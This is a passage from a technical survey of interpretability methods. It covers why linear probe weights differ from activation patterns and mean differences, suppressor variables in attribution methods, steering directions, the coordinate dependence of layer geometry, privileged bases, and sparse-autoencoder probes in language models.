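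Because of the factor $\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, the formula regresses each channel on all the outputs together. If the outputs are correlated, adding another filter to $W$ can therefore change the patterns of the filters already there. Computing the pattern for one filter at a time avoids this.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion in a simulation with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid. The signal reached the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor reached the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and compared the results with the true pattern.

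| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty on their size | 0.44 |
| Weights, with a penalty that favours sparsity | 0.65 |
| Weights, with a penalty on their squares | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from any of these weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were consistent enough across the 100 datasets to have passed a significance test. The sparsity penalty did not prevent this. A sparse filter can extract a signal that is spread over many channels, so a probe with only five nonzero weights is poor evidence that only five neurons carry the concept.

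Real recordings match the simulation. For each of five brain rhythms measured with 59 scalp electrodes, a single electrical source in a model of the head reproduced the pattern closely (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but the corresponding filter poorly (0.27 to 0.56).

The simplest method in the simulation did as well as the conversion. It computes the covariance of each channel with the class label, without using a classifier. For a concept that is either present or absent, these covariances are proportional to the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

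### A small probe by hand

Suppose that an activation has two entries, and that a concept raises the average of the first by 1 and leaves the average of the second unchanged. The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ is (1, 0). Among activations with the concept, and equally among those without it, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The Fisher discriminant, which maximises the separation between the two groups relative to the spread within them, has weights proportional to $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix:

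$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight of −0.8 improves detection. If the variation is Gaussian, the first entry alone ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it 76 percent of the time, and the probe does so 88 percent of the time. These rates are AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.88, where chance is 0.5. Multiplying the weights (1, −0.8) by $\Sigma_W$ gives (0.36, 0), which is in the direction of the mean difference again.

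Other choices of the numbers give other weights.

| Mean difference | Within-class covariance | Weights, scaled so that the first is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | (1, −0.8) |
| (1, 0) | −0.8 | (1, 0.8) |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | (1, 0) |

In the first three rows, the concept has the same effect on the activation, so the second weight depends only on how the two entries vary together for other reasons. In the fourth row, the concept raises the second entry, but that entry's weight is negative. In the last row, the concept raises the second entry by 0.8, but the weight is zero because the second entry adds no information about the concept once the first is known. In a trained network, much of the within-class variation presumably comes from other concepts in the same text, so the weights for one concept partly reflect the others.

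### Attribution methods that inherit the problem

Many tools for explaining a model score the importance of each input, and most of these tools give a suppressor a nonzero score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores exactly for a two-feature problem like the one above, with an adjustable correlation between the features.

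The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so gradients give the suppressor a score equal to its weight. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, also give it a nonzero score. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across examples and measures the rise in error, does too, because shuffling the suppressor breaks the cancellation. So do SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features, and counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision.

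Two kinds of plot show why. A partial dependence plot varies the second feature while averaging over the first as if the two were unrelated, so with the weights (1, −0.8), the score falls by 0.8 for each unit of the second feature. A marginal plot averages the score over the cases that actually have a given value of the second feature. In those cases the first feature is also 0.8 higher, on average, for each unit of the second, which offsets the fall and makes the plot flat. The marginal plot, the pattern, and FIRM, a measure based on how much the marginal plot varies, all give the suppressor exactly zero.

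Even a version of SHAP that takes the data's correlations into account gives the suppressor a nonzero score. Shapley values, the method from game theory behind SHAP, can also be used to divide up the explained variance. The suppressor then gets zero if a single trained model supplies the numbers for every combination of features, but a nonzero value if one trains a separate model for each combination.

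Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want explanation methods, at a minimum, to give nonzero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for it, and a doctor who sees that age is "important" may wrongly conclude that older people are more at risk. Similarly, a high importance score for gender may mean only that the model uses it to remove gender-related variation from its other inputs.

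Such a score correctly describes the model's function, since editing the age in the input while leaving the blood pressure unchanged does change the output, but it is wrong as a description of who gets the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives an example in which $x_2$ has a nonzero weight even though it is independent of the target $y$. In the example, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and both weights equal 1. When $x_2$ rises in the world, $x_1$ falls by the same amount and the output stays at $y$, but raising only the recorded value of $x_2$ raises the output.

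### Weights and mean differences in language models

Two papers from 2026 measured how far apart these vectors are in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out step-by-step reasoning for questions from 25 reasoning tasks. They then copied each activation from that reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and noted whether the answer was now correct. Probes trained to predict this from the activation alone had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

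There were 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The comparison uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

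The weights also changed more with the training data than the patterns and mean differences did. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and trained every probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 (Llama) and 0.84 (Qwen) for the weights, and 0.99 for both the patterns and the mean differences. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions would probably differ more.

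*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, such as when one asks for a structured data format and the other for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the developer in only 10 percent of these cases. To predict which instruction the model would follow, the paper computes three directions from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

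| Direction | Best balanced accuracy over the layers |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.81 |
| Mean difference adjusted by the within-class covariance | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression weights | 0.92 |

The absolute cosine, averaged over the layers, was 0.022 between the mean difference and its covariance-adjusted version, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic weights, and 0.296 between the adjusted version and the logistic weights. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. The three directions are not equally good detectors. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the two instructions reached 0.80, and the mean difference hardly improves on that.

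The covariance-adjusted direction was the best detector, but it worked poorly for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of the conflicts and counted only coherent answers. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2 percent of these answers. Adding the covariance-adjusted direction raised this to 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53 percent.

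So probe weights can sometimes steer well, but none of the four probes did so alone. At a strength where their averaged weights reached 39.5 percent, the single probes reached between 11 and 26 percent. Averaging may have removed parts of the weights that were specific to one conflict, such as those that cancel noise, though the experiment does not show this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also did not steer with the plain mean difference, which is the most obvious comparison.

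### Between the best probe and the best steering direction

The mean difference and the discriminant are two ends of a continuous family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the covariance has its full effect and the result is the discriminant (or its nearest equivalent, if there are too few examples to invert $\Sigma_W$). When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the result is the mean difference. For the small probe above, the direction is $(1, -0.8/(1+\lambda))$, so it goes from (1, −0.8) at $\lambda=0$ to (1, −0.4) at $\lambda=1$ and about (1, −0.07) at $\lambda=10$. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is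 1 in this example.

They tested the family on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. They used every direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared the directions at strengths that produced the same amount of side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

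Probing worked best at about $\tau$ to $3\tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at larger values, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For the concept of truth, the direction at $\tau$ changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. In Gemma, the mean difference for truth was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it still changed the model's behaviour.

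Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer towards truth. Their rule allows the steering and probing ranges to overlap, but the ranges overlapped in only four of the 59 cases.

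Exactly which direction steers best is less certain. For reviews, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction in between had 27 to 56 percent more effect. But the probing used long excerpts from the reviews, while the steering used short ones with an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the direction at $\tau$ had only 22 to 54 percent of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 percent in Qwen. The separation between probing and steering remained in all six combinations.

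Most of this can be explained by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Under this assumption, the effect of a direction depends on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard one can push before the side effect reaches its limit. The resulting predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured curves. In the small probe, part of the push from adding (1, −0.8) to an activation lowers the second entry, which the concept does not do. For reviews in Llama and Qwen, however, intermediate directions had more effect than the assumption predicts, so other components also matter there.

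These results apply to directions computed from a formula. Logistic probes have the same ideal direction if the two classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, but a probe trained on fewer examples than dimensions may learn a different one.

### Carrying a direction into another model

Probe weights and steering vectors also transfer between models differently. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text, one map in each direction. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B converts it. A probe scores activations, so to use A's probe in B, one maps B's activations into A's space and applies the weights there. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights by the transpose of the map from B to A.

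Probes transferred between models better than mean differences did. They kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The evidence for this difference is limited. AUROC has a ceiling, and on a scale without one the probes kept 65 to 79 percent and came out ahead in 9 of 12 combinations. The maps also fitted the truth and review texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering. By the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The twelve comparisons are also not independent, because they involve only three models.

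The clearest finding comes from transferring the same vector, Gemma's mean difference, to Llama and Qwen in two ways. It had 62 to 81 percent of the steering effect of those models' own mean differences when transferred as a displacement, but almost none (−13 to 7 percent) when transferred as if it were a probe. Transferring a direction between models therefore requires knowing whether it is used to read activations or to change them.

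### What the mean difference picks up

The mean difference is steadier than the probe weights and usually better for steering, but it includes every other concept that is correlated with the target in the data.

Suppose that a legal topic raises the first entry of an activation by 1 and a formal tone raises the second by 1, and that both entries also have independent noise with variance 0.04. In some dataset, 80 percent of the legal texts are formal and 20 percent of the others are. The mean difference for "legal" is then (1, 0.6), although the legal topic itself affects only the first entry. Steering with it would make texts more formal as well as more legal. Within each class, the first entry has variance 0.04 and the second has 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so the weights are proportional to

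$$\left(\frac{1}{0.04},\; \frac{0.6}{0.20}\right) = (25,\; 3),$$

or (1, 0.12). Here the weights are much closer than the mean difference to what the legal topic does on its own. If half of the texts in each class were formal, both vectors would be (1, 0).

The two vectors describe different associations, as the two treatment effects did in the kidney-stone data. The 0.6 is a marginal association, found by comparing legal texts with other texts while holding nothing fixed. The 0.12 is conditional and measures how much the second entry adds to the prediction when the first is already known. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns highlight channels belonging to any process correlated with the one under study. They consider this the less serious fault, because those channels are statistically related to the target, while weights can also highlight channels that are not.

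Mehrafarin and Konstas measured a cosine of 0.99 between five versions of a mean difference from different training runs, but this stability does not show whether the direction includes other concepts. All five versions came from the same task, with the same accidental correlations, and averages over many activations are easy to estimate, so one would expect them to agree this closely either way.

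A stable direction isn't necessarily useful either. Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a separate direction for each question, by subtracting half the average of the activations that led to wrong answers from the average of those that led to right ones. Turning Llama's activation to point along this direction raised its accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, but the method can't solve new questions because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent, so whatever the questions had in common was not enough to produce the right answers.

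A pattern computed from a probe is also limited by the quality of the probe. In the small example with mean difference (1, 0), suppose training had failed to find the suppressor and produced the weights (1, 0). If half of the examples have the concept, multiplying these weights by the total covariance matrix gives (1.25, 0.8). Dividing by the output's variance, 1.25, gives the pattern (1, 0.64), whose second entry should be 0 because the concept does not change it. The probe's output still contains the shared noise, so everything correlated with that noise appears in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Computing the mean difference directly from the labels avoids this problem.

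Steering does not reliably identify the right direction, either. Sadeghi and Becker transferred the mean differences for positive reviews from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet steering with them produced 72 and 70 percent of its effect. Gemma's own mean difference seems to consist largely of components that neither detect the concept nor change the behaviour.

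A researcher can remove a known correlation by balancing the data, for example by choosing equally many formal texts for both classes, or by comparing pairs of texts that differ only in the target concept. This helps if the correlation is only an accident of where the data came from, but if formality is part of what makes a text legal, balancing removes part of the concept. Balancing also works only for concepts that someone has thought of and can label, so any others correlated with the target stay in the mean difference.

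## Rotating and rescaling the coordinates of a layer

In Llama, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30, but this number depends on the model's coordinates. One can often stretch or rotate a layer's activations and change the next layer to match. The resulting network has exactly the same outputs but different neurons and different angles between its directions.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

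Suppose a layer produces the activation $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace $h$ by $Mh$ and $W$ by $WM^{-1}$ without changing what the rest of the network receives, because $WM^{-1}Mh = Wh$. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) calls this a gauge freedom, a physics term for a choice of description that doesn't affect what happens.

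A writing vector $d$ is a displacement of the activation, so it becomes $Md$. A reading vector $r$ becomes $M^{-\top}r$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $M$, because this keeps the unit's value the same:

$$(M^{-\top}r)\cdot(Mh) = r^\top M^{-1}Mh = r\cdot h.$$

A probe converted in this way gives every input the same score as before. A unit with both vectors converted is active on the same inputs, and raising it has the same effect, so its label still fits. But lengths and angles change, as the table shows for two units with perpendicular writing vectors when the second axis is stretched by a factor of 3.

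| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing vectors | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 3) and (1, −3) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | −0.8 |
| Reading vectors | (½, ½) and (½, −½) | (½, ⅙) and (½, −⅙) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cosine between the first unit's own two vectors | 1 | 0.6 |
| An activation | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| The first unit's value on it | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who looked only at the writing vectors would call the two concepts unrelated in the first column and nearly opposite in the second, although both columns describe the same network.

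Displacements and probe weights convert differently when an axis is stretched, so using one in place of the other gives results that depend on the coordinates. A mean difference is a displacement, so stretching an axis can change its accuracy as a probe. Stretching can also change the effect of steering with probe weights.

Ridge-penalised probes depend on the coordinates too. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training error, which favours small weights. Suppose that both entries of an activation equal a signal $s$. Any two weights that add up to 1 recover $s$, and a very small ridge penalty selects (½, ½), which has the smallest sum of squares. Stretching the second entry to $3s$ changes the best weights to (0.1, 0.3). In the original coordinates these are (0.1, 0.9), so the probe now relies mostly on the second entry. The two probes give the same output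 whenever the two entries are equal, but on the activation (1, 0) the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.1.

A rotation preserves lengths, angles and ridge penalties, but it changes how many neurons a concept involves. After a random rotation of the whole space, a concept that used to raise a single neuron's activation affects nearly all of the neurons.

Cain measured how much a layer's geometry can change while the predictions stay the same. In a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, an invertible change to the hidden layer, undone in the classifier, altered the cosine between two images' activations by 0.13 on average. The overlap between an image's ten nearest neighbours before and after (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either set) averaged 0.72, so about eight of the ten stayed. In a network for small colour photographs, a transformation that stretched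 one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37 percent of the images. The predictions stay the same as a matter of algebra, so the experiments add only the size of the distortion. They don't show that training would ever produce such stretched coordinates.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

One remedy is to agree on a standard way of measuring angles. Cain suggests whitening, which multiplies the activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Afterwards every direction has variance 1. Before whitening, the variances along the main axes of the data in the digits network ranged from 0.015 to 36.6.

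The cosine between two writing vectors $u$ and $v$ in whitened coordinates is

$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}}.$$

The whitened cosine stays the same under any change of coordinates, because $\Sigma$ changes along with the vectors. If the covariance matrix in the example starts as the identity, the stretch turns the two variances into 1 and 9. The numerator for (1, 3) and (1, −3) is then $1 - 9/9 = 0$, so the whitened cosine is 0 before and after the stretch. For reading vectors, $\Sigma$ replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the whitened cosine is the correlation between the two units' values. Whitening also makes a probe's weights parallel to its pattern, so the cosine of 0.30 measured between them in Llama would become 1.

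Whitening has two drawbacks. The covariance matrix depends on the texts or images used to estimate it, so two researchers with different data get different angles. Whitening also magnifies directions that hardly vary, where the variation may be mostly noise. In the digits network, it stretched the direction with the smallest variance about 49 times as much as the one with the largest.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) propose another standard in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. A concept such as gender then corresponds to differences between these vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". Their causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes two concepts perpendicular if each can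 vary freely without the other, as gender and language can. If such concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, one can use

$$\langle \gamma,\gamma'\rangle = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is whitening again, with the vocabulary in place of a sample of text. It avoids the choice of a sample, but it gives a rare token as much influence as a common one. And because the metric is designed to make unrelated concepts perpendicular, finding that they are perpendicular is only a check on its assumptions.

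Both standards fix the angles between directions but don't pick out any particular directions. Whitened activations stay white after any rotation, so whitening gives no reason to label the neurons instead of some other set of perpendicular directions.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a random basis is as good as the neurons for inspecting a layer. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, and collected the test images that most activated a single neuron. They then did the same for random directions. The images in each set had something in common, whether the set came from a neuron or a random direction. For example, one neuron responded most to digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop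 at the lower left. However, they judged the images by eye and showed only a few sets.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept's marked regions by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04 for some concept, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

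A random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer reduced this number by 80 percent, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the rotated layer contains the same information. The drop therefore reflects only a change in how well the concepts line up with single units.

The disagreement probably comes mainly from the tests, since both teams studied AlexNet, although Bau and colleagues used a version trained on scenes instead of objects. The few images that lie furthest along any direction have similar activations, so we would expect them to look alike, but it is harder for a direction to match a marked concept across a whole dataset.

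Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found that whether neurons are more interpretable than rotated directions depends on the nonlinearity. They repeated the rotation experiment on three image classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged), rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. In a ResNet-50 trained without these final ReLUs, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks them, rotation increased the number. However, the two networks without final ReLUs had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, which left fewer for rotation to remove.

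### Privileged bases

A small calculation shows why a ReLU makes neurons special. Applied to the activation (−1, 1), it gives (0, 1). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees first gives (−1.41, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). No adjustment to the next layer can then recover the activation.

Godfrey and colleagues identify which changes of coordinates a nonlinearity $\sigma$ allows. An invertible matrix $A$ is allowed if there is an invertible matrix $B$ such that $\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)$ for every $x$, because the next layer can then undo $B$. For a ReLU, they prove that the only allowed changes are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. These are exactly the changes that send each neuron's positive axis to the positive axis of some neuron.

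| Where the activation is | Changes that the next layers can undo |
|---|---|
| Just before a purely linear layer | Any invertible matrix |
| At a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons |
| At a sigmoid, which squeezes each entry between 0 and 1 | Reordering of neurons |

A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the network's own operations single out. The neurons at a ReLU form one, up to order and scale. This allows single neurons to have stable meanings but doesn't guarantee it, since a neuron can still respond to several unrelated concepts. Training can narrow the choice of basis further. As Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some scales over others.

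### The axes of a language model

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Many models normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides each activation by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation leaves this quantity unchanged, so, as *ARO* (2026) points out, rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's function exactly the same. RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned number, but one can first move these numbers into the next layer's weights. *PrismQuant* (2026) does this and rotates the stream to make a model easier to store at low numerical precision. A general stretch does not preserve the model's function, because it changes the quantity that RMSNorm divides by.

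The architecture thus gives no reason to prefer the residual stream's own coordinate axes to any other perpendicular axes. Training might give one, because the usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so does not treat all directions alike. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes earlier findings that some coordinates have different statistics from other directions.

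de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the size of the preference in 12 language models. They ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences, matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in the other, and checked the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation of one model. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs. Even two models that differed only in their random seed reached just 0.30.

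When they matched units to brain scans of people reading the sentences, rotation again lowered the average correlation, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The models' own axes also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than randomly rotated axes did, but in nearly every comparison an optimised rotation matched them better than the models' own axes. de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". The word "partially" is important, because most of the agreement between models remains after a random rotation.

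Other experiments suggest that training leaves much of the choice of coordinates open. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine training runs of a small model and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) aligned two models the size of GPT-2 small by the directions they use to score tokens, then compared the directions of concepts in their intermediate layers. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of a single model.

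Oskin also tried to choose the basis in advance, by drawing a random basis for each run and adding a penalty on correlations between the activation's coordinates in that basis. Seven of eight runs trained successfully. The total squared size of these correlations was 3 to 28 times smaller in the prescribed basis than in other bases. Scores on language tests stayed within the normal range, and perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose slightly from 19.1 to 19.5. This shows that a model can adopt a basis chosen in advance, but uncorrelated coordinates need not each stand for one concept.

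A transformer's MLP layers are different, because they apply a nonlinearity to each of their neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do. About 100 of them were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP layer. In late layers, more than half of the active latents closely matched a single neuron (a cosine above 0.7 for both the reading and the writing vector). This is good evidence for a privileged basis, since a transcoder is free to use any directions.

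### Sparse probes in different bases

A probe with few nonzero weights is attractive because readers can list the units it uses. Researchers usually train such a probe with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike the ridge penalty, this sum changes under rotation. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but after a rotation by 45 degrees the same probe has weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and a sum of 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours concepts that lie along the chosen axes, and the same data can produce a different probe in a different basis.

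If SAE latents match a model's concepts better than neurons do, sparse probes on latents should need less data and generalise better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

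To avoid choosing methods by their test results, the study used validation data to select the best method for each task, first from the five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding them also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for instance in language.

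This comparison tested the whole method more than the basis, because the two sides used different penalties and different numbers of inputs, and an SAE loses some information when it encodes an activation. The latents did make the probes easier to inspect. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected latents responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Dropping the latents with irrelevant labels improved the probe on texts in other languages.

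Selecting latents by their mean difference also depends on scale. If one doubles a latent's writing vector and halves its value, the reconstruction stays the same, but the latent's mean difference halves, so it may drop out of the selection. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) note this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They still selected by mean difference without correcting for scale, because they selected 1,024 latents and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that the correction helps only when selecting fewer than 32.

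Later studies disagree about SAE probes, partly because they differ in the latents they select, the classifier, the competing method and how they combine tokens (*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2026). In the study of 113 tasks, for example, SAE probes that combined information from many tokens looked better than ordinary probes, but the advantage disappeared once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The SAE probe was less accurate but put most of its weight on a few latents, while the probe on raw activations had many small weights and no large ones.

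Such a short list does not prove that the latents are the model's real units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that sparse probes stayed accurate even when core parts of the SAE kept their random starting values throughout training. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

### Interactions and causal roles

Whether two units interact can also depend on the basis. If an output equals $x_1x_2$, the effect of raising one unit depends on the value of the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, with $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, turns the output into $(u^2-v^2)/2$, to which each new unit contributes separately. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) therefore treats the choice of coordinates as a hypothesis to test. In an experiment on a transformer built from a known program, describing the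 effects well required interaction terms in some bases but not in others.

The causal role of a single direction can change in the same way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) construct a tiny network that maps a number $x$ to the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries $x$ to the output. They call the first neuron disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

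They test directions by activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from another input. When the input is 1, patching in the third neuron's value from an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0), which combines the disconnected and dormant neurons, also changes the output to 5, because the hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and $2\cdot2+1 = 5$. The difference in the first neuron now changes both neurons, which activates the dormant second one. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion, because the direction seems to carry the signal although neither of its neurons does.

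In their appendix, they describe the same network in a rotated basis that has this direction as one of its axes.

| Direction | Value for input $x$ | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | $x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| (0, 0, 1) | $x$ | 1 | Carries the signal |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | $-1.22x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
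| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The first three rows are the original axes and the last three are the rotated ones. In the rotated description, the "illusory" direction carries the whole signal, and the original third neuron is now the illusory one because it combines the disconnected and dormant axes. Every patching experiment gives the same result in both descriptions, and since this network is entirely linear, nothing in it favours one description over the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example.

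A real model provides more evidence than the toy network about which direction carries the information. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give something to somebody, so that the right next word is "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names, and patching the one they found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Patching the whole layer didn't reduce the preference at all. The layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Removing the direction's component in those dimensions should have made no difference, but the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction they found in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in a similar test. A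 rotation that made the MLP direction the true carrier would have to mix the activations of separate parts of the model, and the toy network has no such parts.

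## How latents in one sparse dictionary compete

Even when a layer's coordinates stay fixed, the value of a sparse autoencoder's latent depends on which other latents are active on the same input. The latents' writing vectors overlap, so what one latent accounts for is not left for the others. Training also adjusts the latents to one another, which changes which inputs activate each one.

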